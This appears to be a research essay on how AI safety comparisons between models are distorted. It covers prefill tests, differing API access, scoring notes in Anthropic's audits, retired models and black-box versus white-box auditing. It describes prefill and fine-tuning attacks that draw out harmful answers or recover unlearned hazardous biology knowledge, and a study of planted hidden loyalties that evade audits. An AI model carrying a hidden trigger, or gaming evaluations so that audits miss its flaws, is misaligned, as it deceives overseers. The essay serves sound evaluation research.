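In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, mostly with reasoning on, and compared the results with those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models. OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company had different access to the other's models and knew its own much better.

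Anthropic's API doesn't separate a developer's instructions from the system's the way OpenAI's does, so OpenAI left out every test that depended on developer messages. That was fair to Claude, but the comparison omitted part of what OpenAI normally measures.

Another test had a bias that OpenAI itself pointed out. The test replayed, word for word, conversations in which human testers had gotten particular models to break their system instructions, using them on the other models. OpenAI had built the set to probe its own models, so it could miss Claude's weaknesses. Suppose two models each have 100 weaknesses and share 30 of them. Conversations that expose 50 of the first model's weaknesses will, on average, expose only 15 of the second's, so the second will look more than three times as robust.

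In Anthropic's half of the exercise, some tests relied on prefill, which OpenAI's API did not offer to external users, so an outsider could have repeated them on Claude Opus 4 but not on o3. Anthropic also left out o3-pro. Its reason, quoted by VentureBeat, was that the model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports." The results therefore don't show how o3-pro would have compared with the other models.

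### How Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a comparison in which the newer model lacks a feature the older one had. Any customer could write the opening words of Opus 4.5's answers, but Anthropic no longer offered customers this option with Opus 4.6. Anthropic compared the two models in its automated behavioral audit, in which an auditor model probes the target and a scorer model grades the transcripts.

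Anthropic still let the auditor use partial-turn prefill, but told it to use partial-turn prefill less and full-turn prefill more than in past audits, on every target. When scoring Opus 4.6, Anthropic also told the scorer that behavior in response to partial-turn prefill is not an opportunity for real-world misuse and so should not count toward many of the scoring criteria. It then reported susceptibility to full-turn prefill only, and found a slight improvement over Opus 4.5.

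In the main text, Anthropic writes that it evaluates all targets with the same auditor, scorer and instructions, but the footnote about the added note mentions it only for Opus 4.6. Models in one system card are usually compared under the same conditions, but on the affected criteria these models apparently weren't.

The note can make the newer model look safer than an older one that behaves the same way. In a hypothetical example, two models behave identically in 100 investigations each, graded from 1 (no concern) to 10. In 90 of them the auditor doesn't use partial-turn prefill, and the average grade is 1.5. In the other 10, prefill draws out bad behavior, and the average is 4.5. The older model, for which everything counts, scores 1.8 overall. If Anthropic had left those 10 transcripts out for the newer model, it would have scored 1.5. Under the note, however, they stay in the average,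 and the scorer must disregard the behavior that prefill drew out. If nothing else in them is concerning, each gets a 1, as if the model had passed the test, and the newer model scores 1.45.

The size of the real effect is unknown, because Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts included partial-turn prefill or which criteria the note covered. The auditor's new instructions would have made the effect smaller. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as comparable to Opus 4.5 on overall misaligned behavior. With equal scoring, Opus 4.6 might have come out slightly worse, or the result might have been the same.

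The note makes sense for cooperation with misuse, because customers could use partial-turn prefill against the older model but not the newer one, so the newer model was less exposed. It would make less sense for a criterion such as intent to sabotage, which concerns what the model tends to do, regardless of who wrote the first few words. Anthropic could have resolved this with little extra work by scoring the existing transcripts of both models with and without the note and publishing both results.

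By July 2026 the mismatch had disappeared. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares that model with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 over about 3,200 investigations each. None of the four accepts partial-turn prefill from the general public, so the same exclusion would now affect them all equally. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the audit, which is good evidence about what customers can get it to do. But the published measures still cover only full-turn prefill, so they don't show whether the newer models recover better once a harmful answer has begun.

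### The comparison across developers in the same document

The system card for Opus 4.6 also compares it with other companies' models, using a quite different method. Anthropic ran this comparison with Petri, an open-source tool that performs a similar audit on models from any developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 acted as auditors, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded every transcript. Each target went through the same 362 investigations, and its score was the average of the three judges' grades. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 ranked at or near the top on the safety measures.

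| | Anthropic's own audit | Petri comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Claude models | Models from several developers |
| Investigations per model | About 2,400 | 362 |
| Judges | One Claude model | Models from three companies |
| Scoring note for one target | Yes, for Opus 4.6 | None reported |
| Separate measure of prefill | Full-turn only | None |

The Petri design is better for ranking developers, because the judges come from competing companies and Anthropic reports no special rule for any one model. But it is less useful for measuring alignment depth, because none of the measures in the comparison isolates a model's behavior after a prefill. A deeply aligned model and a shallowly aligned one could therefore get the same scores.

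Even this comparison was not entirely uniform. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes the method, explains that each target ran at its default sampling settings and that the Anthropic and OpenAI models ran without thinking, to draw out more varied behavior. Default settings differ between developers, so the models may have been sampled differently. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cannot be tested without thinking, because they always reason. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to each other, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave.

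Restrictions on some models can change the default test for all models, as happened with Petri. *Core Concepts*, part of Petri's original documentation, lists prefilling the target's responses among the auditor's standard tools. Notes on the tool by a developer, hsiangjenli, reproduce the 2025 code for comparing several models at once, which had prefill on by default. In the current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, prefill is off by default "since many frontier models no longer allow prefill". Testers can turn it back on, but the standard audit now omits it even for open models, which would accept it.

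Scores from different versions of the tool may differ even if the models behave the same. The published accounts of the January and February 2026 comparisons describe the auditors, judges and number of runs, but not whether prefill was on. If it was on, the auditor could have used it to influence some targets, but others, including Opus 4.6 through its public API, would have rejected it.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people across the industry will see the tool's results as neutral. But the developers of the tested models still decide which of Petri's features will work, and Meridian Labs warns users that these developers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests.

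### Why open models can look worse

Researchers can run any test in the literature on an open model, but only those the developer permits on a closed one. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine studied prefill attacks on open-weight models, which accept prefill natively, and note that closed models typically rely on external defenses. Studies of this kind add measured failures to the record of open models but not to that of a closed model with equally shallow safety training.

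The imbalance grows if a comparison highlights each model's worst result. Suppose each test has an independent 20% chance of exposing a serious failure in either model. A model given eight tests then has an 83% chance of at least one serious failure, compared with 36% for a model whose interface allows only two.

Running the same test on open and closed models doesn't always make the comparison fair. In the study by Fraser and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning made two open models less safe but appeared to make GPT-4o mini safer, possibly because OpenAI had added its own safety measures. The results favor the closed model, but part of its advantage might come from OpenAI's training service rather than the model itself.

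Nobody can recall published weights, and a user who removes the refusals from a downloaded model doesn't face a classifier afterwards. A comparison of what the public can do with each model should count both facts against open models, but the same numbers aren't evidence that the open developer trained its model less carefully.

This confusion could influence policy. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who worries that researchers could lose access to Chinese models. He argues that open-weight models are especially valuable for research because people can study and modify them more freely. If rankings penalize a model for every test its developer permits, developers can improve their models' rankings by permitting fewer tests.

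### Results that nobody can repeat

The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic is already almost impossible to rerun. Anthropic has retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. OpenAI will shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and its other three models in the exercise by mid-January 2027. After that, neither developer will offer any of the six models to ordinary customers. Even in 2025, those customers could not have repeated the exercise exactly because they could not relax the safeguards.

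OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published the results, and described the new model as substantially better on several of the weaknesses found. GPT-5 will shut down on the same day as o3.

Some access to closed models continues after their retirement. Anthropic provides it through a program for researchers, and some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team. Both routes require the company's consent, and dedicated capacity may be too expensive for a small laboratory.

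A laboratory that wants to repeat a published test has to do so quickly, before the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It announced the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months ahead. Notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks, less time than most journals need to review a paper. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals dashboard and API to close on November 30, 2026, so researchers who kept their graders there needed to export them.

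Developers sometimes remove settings that earlier studies used while keeping the model available. In August 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from version 1.0 of its Python library. A laboratory repeating a temperature study on an older Claude model would need an earlier version of the library or a workaround, even if the model still accepts the settings.

When researchers save a model's transcripts, others can grade them again with a better judge or a stricter definition of harm after the model is no longer available. But the transcripts can't show how the model would have responded to a new disturbance, such as 20 supplied tokens instead of 5.

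### Four ways to handle a missing test

Suppose an open model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, 60% of requests with a prefill, and 90% of requests after a fixed amount of harmful fine-tuning. A closed model gives harmful answers to 5% of plain requests, and its API allows neither of the other tests.

| Method | Open model | Closed model | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available scores | 50.7% | 5% | Closed |
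| Missing tests counted as safe | 50.7% | 1.7% | Closed |
| Shared test only | 2% | 5% | Open |
| Average with bounds for missing tests | 50.7% | 1.7% to 68.3% | Undecided |

Averaging the available scores makes the closed model look ten times safer than the open one, although it did worse on the only test both models took. The open model looks less safe because its average includes two harder tests. Counting the missing tests as safe distorts the comparison even more, because it gives the closed model credit for tests it didn't take.

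Comparing the models only on the shared test avoids this problem and is the right basis for a claim about plain requests. On the 330 requests of HEx-PHI, the two rates would mean about 7 harmful answers versus 16 or 17, a difference only slightly larger than chance would often produce. Ranking the models by this test alone would also hide how quickly the open model's safety disappears when someone disturbs it, which is the most important fact about that model.

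Bounds keep all the data and show what is missing. Let $r_j$ be a model's harmful-answer rate on test $j$ and $w_j$ the weight of that test, with weights that add up to 1. If $S$ is the set of tests with results and $M$ the set of missing ones, the overall score $R$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j r_j \;\le\; R \;\le\; \sum_{j \in S} w_j r_j + \sum_{j \in M} w_j$$

The gap between the bounds equals the total weight of the missing tests. That weight is two thirds here, so the closed model's range is wide.

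A study can narrow the range by making assumptions, provided it states them. For example, if a disturbance never makes a model safer, each missing rate is at least 5%, and the closed model's lower bound rises to 5%. Even this plausible assumption can fail for a served system, as GPT-4o mini's apparent improvement after fine-tuning shows.

The closed model does worse overall only if its two missing rates, after fine-tuning and with a prefill, average more than 73.5%. If fine-tuning raised its rate to 90%, as it did for the open model, its prefill rate would have to exceed 57%. The early results on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 make 90% quite believable, at least for a fine-tuning service with light moderation. So the closed model's lead in the first row of the table depends mainly on its prefill rate, which nobody outside the company can measure.

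However missing data is handled, the average still depends on arbitrary weights for each test. A company that only offers a chat product might reasonably give fine-tuning no weight, while someone worried about stolen model weights might give it nearly all the weight. Separate results for each test, with missing results left blank, are more useful than any single score.

### Should a test count if users cannot run it?

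Leaving the gap blank may still seem unfair to a developer that has removed a dangerous feature. The argument for excluding such a test altogether goes as follows:

1. A safety comparison should show how much harm people could do with a deployed model.
2. People can use the model only through the interface that its developer provides.
3. The interface does not accept partial-turn prefill.
4. Nothing else puts the model in the position that a prefill would put it in.
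5. Harmful behavior after a prefill therefore adds nothing to the harm people could do, and should not count against the deployed model.

Anthropic's note to its scorer was a short version of this argument. It didn't include premise 4, but the conclusion needs it.

Premise 1 covers one good use of a comparison. People also compare models to learn which training methods work and what to expect from the next model, and for those purposes the weights matter more than the current interface.

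Premise 2 fails if someone steals the weights. A thief can run the model without classifiers, write the opening words of its answers and train it further. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic lists security controls against weight theft among its protections against chemical and biological misuse, and describes the remaining catastrophic risk in that category as low but not negligible.

An attack that a closed model's interface prevents today may become possible later. Google opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to supervised fine-tuning eleven weeks after the model's general release. A comparison published at launch that dismissed fine-tuning as irrelevant to that model would have been out of date before the end of the year. A developer could just as easily restore prefill, or offer it to selected customers.

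Premise 4 is the weakest, because a model can end up partway through a harmful answer without a customer putting it there. Across millions of conversations, a model will eventually produce an unlikely first token. When a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, a fallback model may have to continue text that another model began. Agents also continue work from earlier steps and from other agents. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would continue an invented record of compromised safety research, though the scenario was set inside an AI company rather than on the public API.

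The importance of prefill results depends on the share of harmful requests, $q$, that reach the model under conditions equivalent to a prefill. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 1% of plain requests and 90% of prefilled ones, and model B to 2% and 10%. Their overall rates are $1 + 89q$ and $2 + 8q$ percent, so A is worse when $q$ exceeds about 1.2%. A is therefore the better product if prefill is truly impossible, but B is better if even one harmful request in fifty arrives under such conditions.

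Developers can reasonably reply that they protect the weights and deploy the model inside a system meant to cope with its weaknesses. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored slightly worse on some alignment measures when its safeguards could pass requests to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic still considers the full system safer and harder to exploit than Opus 5 alone, partly because the older model is less capable of helping with anything dangerous, and testing Opus 5 alone would not show this benefit.

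Deeper safety training probably offers little protection if a well-resourced thief steals the model. Even the model whose safety training Qi and colleagues had deepened remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, so a competent thief could retrain a model that resisted prefill. Resistance to prefill therefore should not get much credit in a theft scenario. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents or interrupted answers, where nobody retrains the model.

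The best argument for giving developers credit when they remove a feature is that they otherwise gain nothing in the rankings by removing it, even when the removal protects people. Publishing two scores would solve this. A score for the served system should leave out what customers can't do and give the developer full credit for restricting it. A score for the model should include the disturbance that the removed feature allowed, or mark it as missing. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 combined the two, so readers couldn't tell how much of any improvement came from training and how much from changes to the API.

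### What a comparison should disclose

Most of these distortions would do little damage if readers knew about them, so a published comparison should state the model version, dates, provider, settings, safeguards and missing tests.

A published comparison should give each model's full identifier, because a familiar name can cover several models. OpenAI, for example, lists two versions of GPT-4o still in service, from August and November 2024. The comparison should also give the first and last day of testing, since classifiers and hidden instructions can change while the identifier stays the same.

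Providers can handle the same setting differently even when they serve identical weights. If a customer sends a non-default temperature to Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API returns an error, while OpenRouter ignores the setting. Someone who tested the model at two temperatures through OpenRouter would get two samples from the same distribution and might report that temperature doesn't affect the model's safety. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its general setting for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate setting called verbosity worked. A study from that spring that found no difference between low and high effort through OpenRouter may not have changed the effort.

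The reported settings should include those the tester left at their defaults, because defaults vary between models and change over time. At a minimum, readers need the sampling values, the effort level, whether the model reasoned before answering, the system prompt and the number of tries per request. If the test used prefill, they need to know whether it was partial-turn or full-turn. For an automated audit, they also need any instructions to the judge that applied to only some of the models.

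The study should report whether classifiers and fallback were active, how many requests they blocked, and whether the developer relaxed any safeguards for the test. The accounts of the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic mention the relaxed safeguards; without that fact, readers would assume the results applied to the public products.

Comparison tables need to give the reason for each missing test. The gap looks the same whether the API rejected a feature, moderation blocked a job, the developer suspended an account or the researchers couldn't afford the test, but these reasons have different implications. For the closed model in the example above, the entry could be: "Prefill: rejected by the API. Fine-tuning: not offered. Neither result counted as safe."

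## Whether API tests are enough, and who gets more access

Tests that auditors can't run through an API matter only if the results would change the verdict on a model, and researchers who study AI audits disagree about how often they would. Some argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. Others respond that queries are the one form of access every audit needs. Experiments on open models can settle part of this disagreement, because researchers can test a model through queries alone and then use its weights to find what they missed.

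### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ different strings of 20 tokens, so testers can try only the ones that seem promising. They will usually miss failures that need an unusual input, such as a backdoor that responds to one phrase. Testers can prove that a weakness exists by getting a harmful answer, but they learn little if they don't get one. This premise is hard to dispute, and it holds for any model.

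Casper and colleagues also argue that the tester's choice of queries biases the result. A developer that knows the queries can make this bias worse by correcting the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that outputs give little evidence of why a failure happened, so a fix may not address the cause.

They also argue that access to the internals finds more problems, even in a model that customers will only query. Gradients show which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training had hidden. Internals can even provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users politically. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to users'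 politics, and this is stronger evidence than any list of sample answers.

Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models and then transferred to these closed ones. Casper and colleagues see this as a sign that black-box methods depend on white-box ones, but it also means that outsiders found serious failures in closed models without access to their weights.

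The last premise is that developers can use restricted interfaces, supervised on-site work and contracts to give auditors this access with little risk of the model leaking. Casper and colleagues conclude that audits should report what access the auditors had and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access, but not that every audit needs the weights.

### Black-box access as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four things an auditor could examine: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The first three aren't enough to establish how the model behaves, because the same data or architecture can produce very different models. Querying the trained model shows how it behaves, so Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit.

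Queries have practical advantages too. They expose no trade secrets, let an auditor try situations that haven't arisen yet, and allow the same test to be used on models with different designs. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

To decide when an auditor needs more access, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. A model $f$ complies with a requirement if $g(f) \le 0$, where $g$ measures how far the model exceeds the limit. The auditor presumes either compliance or non-compliance and needs strong evidence to reject that presumption, so the choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes compliance, the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible.

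### Where they disagree

The two positions are compatible as stated, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur say that it isn't enough in every context. They call evidence from other sources less conclusive, but this applies mainly to data, procedures and architecture. They rank access to the weights strictly above queries.

The main disagreement is over how much access auditors should get by default. Casper and colleagues think the risk of leaks is manageable and want deeper access wherever the stakes justify it. Cen and Alur worry more about secrecy, cost and standardization, and would add access only when a specific question requires it. The developer of a closed language model can change its classifiers or hidden instructions after a test, so Cen and Alur overstate their case when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system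 behaves in practice. They also list making audits proof against manipulation as an open problem.

On alignment depth, I think Cen and Alur's framework ends up supporting Casper and colleagues.

Suppose a standard allows at most 5% of answers to be harmful after 20 supplied tokens, so that $g(f) = A(20) - 0.05$. An API that rejects prefill provides no evidence about $A(20)$. If the model is presumed compliant, the developer passes by keeping prefill closed. If it is presumed non-compliant, the developer has to let someone run the test. The presumption can then be rejected at the usual 5% level if 59 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answers.

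Extra access can also reduce the number of test cases an audit needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) analyzes audits in which the model's owner does most of the work and the auditor checks it. If the auditor can only draw random test cases, the number needed grows with $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the size of the discrepancy to detect. It grows with only $1/g$ if the auditor can also choose the random numbers that generate the cases. Ignoring constants, detecting a 1% discrepancy then takes 100 cases instead of 10,000. The result concerns averages over a population, so it doesn't help with rare failures.

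### Checking restricted tests on open models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tests that change only a model's input with tests that change the model itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and saved eight versions of the model from each method. Adding one model published by others brought the total to 65.

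The team then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed the input, and six tampered with the activations or weights. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for the original and for the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
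| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to inputs would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering recovered about nine tenths of it. Only the last method resisted the attacks well, and it left a model that struggled to write fluently. The input column overstates what an ordinary API customer could have found, because two of the five input attacks used gradients, which require the weights.

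The better of two kinds of targeted fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack that the rest of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of them. The hidden attack is a useful check because Casper also led the paper arguing for deeper access. Fine-tuning never took more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

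Fine-tuning gave a conservative upper estimate of what input attacks could achieve, but it poorly predicted which model would resist them best. Among the six methods that left the model fluent, representation rerouting did best against input attacks and second worst against tampering. The success of milder changes, such as fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text, tracked the success of input attacks more closely. Adding tampering results to a statistical prediction of the worst input attack modestly raised the prediction's correlation with the actual result, from 0.77 to 0.83.

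Unlearning removes knowledge, but alignment depth concerns refusals, for which the evidence is weakest. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish whether the success of one predicted the success of the other.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether audits could detect a planted flaw. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to favor a particular party under certain conditions and gave auditors four levels of information. Five black-box techniques detected nothing at the first three levels, even when the auditors knew what conditions set off the behavior. Each combination of technique and model had only 30 answers, so a single result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%,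 but the zeros were consistent.

At the fourth level, a separate automated audit produced 20 transcripts per trained model and drew out loyal behavior in 40% to 70% of them. An untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its transcripts, so even at this level an auditor could easily have accused the wrong model. These results show that black-box tests failed, but not that access to the weights would have succeeded.

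### How much carries over to closed models

For any model, the worst behavior a tester finds is only a lower limit on the worst it can produce. But the size of the gap in Che and colleagues' results does not carry over to leading closed models. All of their models came from one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while leading closed models are far more capable and have had different safety training.

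Fine-tuning also stops being a cautious estimate when the developer controls the training and may add its own protections, as OpenAI possibly did with GPT-4o mini. Closed services are most likely to accept harmless fine-tuning, whose results tracked those of input attacks in the Llama experiments. It would therefore be a promising way to compare closed models if developers disclosed what they add to the training.

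Laboratories could calibrate their own tests in the same way. They could run a full-turn prefill test on a group of open models, measure attack success by $k$ on each, and report how well the test predicts attack success. A dozen models would be too few, because a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, which is too wide to tell whether the test is nearly useless or very good.

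### Researcher programs and retired models

Most programs for outside researchers reduce the cost of testing without giving researchers access to additional features. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program provides free API credits but excludes nonpublic and experimental models. The credits go to work on safety topics that Anthropic considers high priority, so the company influences what researchers study.

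OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, which are valid for a year and can be used on publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy first. At the prices the Canadian team paid, $1,000 would cover fine-tuning 26 copies of GPT-4o mini on Dolly, but OpenAI no longer lets organizations new to its fine-tuning service start fine-tuning jobs.

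Retired Claude models are the exception, because they may allow a measurement that is otherwise unavailable. Anthropic still opens Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 to researchers on request, and these models accepted partial-turn prefill while they were on sale. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to approve requests for Opus 3 liberally. If the old interface still works, a researcher could plot attack success by $k$ for Opus 3, 4, 4.1 and 4.5 and see how depth changed between March 2024 and November 2025. The curves would still describe the served systems, including their filters.

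### Government institutes and verified organizations

Government institutes can get access that no customer has. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could see all of Mythos 5's reasoning in its sabotage test. Agreements can also let testers switch off classifiers to measure the model's own compliance.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes access to an unfiltered model as black-box, because the tester sees only outputs. The term therefore covers both an ordinary customer and an institute testing without filters, but the same harmful-answer rate means different things in the two cases.

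Some testers may also get a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that teaches it to refuse. Anthropic made several for its own tests of Opus 4.6. A helpful-only model has little refusal training left to measure, but it could be a better reference point than the base model. Comparing its token probabilities with the released model's would exclude much of the effect of training unrelated to safety. An evaluator would need full probabilities from both models.

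Time is a serious limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK institute and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers also control much of what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, and that system cards sometimes leave out the methods or even the evaluator's name. Anthropic published the institute's sabotage results for Mythos 5 in its own system card.

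Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organizations verified through a program such as its Cyber Verification Program. Sending the same requests to both models could help show how much of Fable 5.2's safety comes from its safeguards. The comparison would cover only $k=0$, because newer Claude models don't accept partial-turn prefill from customers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover whether these organizations may publish refusal rates.

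### Testing the internals without taking the weights

An auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights to measure the divergence $D_k$. The developer's server could run the released model and the base model on an agreed set of harmful answers and return only the average divergence at each token position, which is 100 numbers for the first 100 tokens. These numbers would reveal far less than the token scores that researchers used to reconstruct part of OpenAI's older models.

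Casper and colleagues describe a more flexible arrangement, in which auditors write their tests using mock versions of the model and data, then submit the code to run on the real ones. Auditors could also fine-tune the model and study its activations this way. Such an interface is hard to design because some outputs that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, may let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

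The auditor also has to trust that the server ran the right model. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, can help by hiding the model from the auditor and the test from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much access a full audit of a company might include. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. The last column applies their levels to alignment depth.

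| Level | Access to models | Time and estimated cost | What it could show about depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions, token scores, classifiers on or off | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Compliance without filters and refusal margins; attack success by $k$ if prefill is included |
| AAL-2 | Some internals; all safeguards removable | Months; $1 million or more | The same, with a check that the tested model is the deployed one |
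| AAL-3 | Full access to all models | Years; several million dollars a year | Divergence, fine-tuning tests and activations |
| AAL-4 | Full access, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Even AAL-1 includes token scores, which customers can't get for GPT-6 Astra. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards would receive the full report, and the public might get a redacted version.

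### Why developers limit access

Misuse is the most serious reason for restricting access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who studies the classifiers learns how to get around them. The concern is much weaker for a retired model or a table of average divergences, so it justifies restricting some measurements more than others.

Developers also fear copying and leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit from their competitors. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict who can see some material.

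Cost is a real constraint, because deeper access takes staff time and can delay a release. Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference* examined the requirements for serving Claude 3 Opus on a small scale and found the problem real but solvable in other ways. But cost explains retiring a model better than it explains refusing prefill on one that is still running.

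### Terms of service and account bans

A researcher without a special agreement tests under the same rules as any customer. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that safety researchers remain bound by its usage policies and should appeal if they think a warning or suspension was a mistake. An appeal may come too late for a study with a deadline. The Canadian team dropped ten requests from part of its GPT-4o mini study for this reason. Such gaps aren't random, because the requests most likely to trigger enforcement are often the most important ones for a safety test.

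Anthropic's terms restrict reverse engineering and duplicating a model's outputs, and its classifiers can block requests on those grounds. Since October 2026, organizations that resell or pass on API access have been able to identify their end customers to Anthropic, so that a ban can apply to one customer instead of the whole organization. A shared research platform could identify its laboratories this way, so that a ban over one laboratory's test doesn't cut off the others.

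Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists approved channels for reporting problems, including bug bounties for weaknesses in its classifiers. Bounties reward people for finding individual failures, but a study of depth needs a failure rate, which requires counting the unsuccessful attacks too.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which would protect good-faith testers from penalties if they follow established practices. They want the protection narrow enough that careless auditors remain liable. For measurements of depth, it would need to cover sending large numbers of harmful requests, not just reporting single flaws. A safe harbor wouldn't make an API accept prefill or return probabilities.

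### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that developers that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test these models. The developer appoints these evaluators, and the commitment gives other researchers no right of access.

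Signatories of the Code must also use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's capabilities, and these should match what potential misusers could do. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the Code's examples of such methods. Fine-tuning is used here to test capabilities, but an evaluator could also record how many training examples it took before refusals disappeared.

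The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to match its wording: black-box access for "best practice", grey-box for "the state of the art" and white-box for "more innovative" methods. Under their interpretation, which isn't binding, a developer could meet the lowest standard without allowing any direct measurement of depth. The external evaluations go into a report that the developer must submit before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

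A developer can skip external evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which may be a poor measure of how deep a model's safety goes. For example, a benchmark of plain requests could miss that two models differ in how susceptible they are to prefill, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 do.
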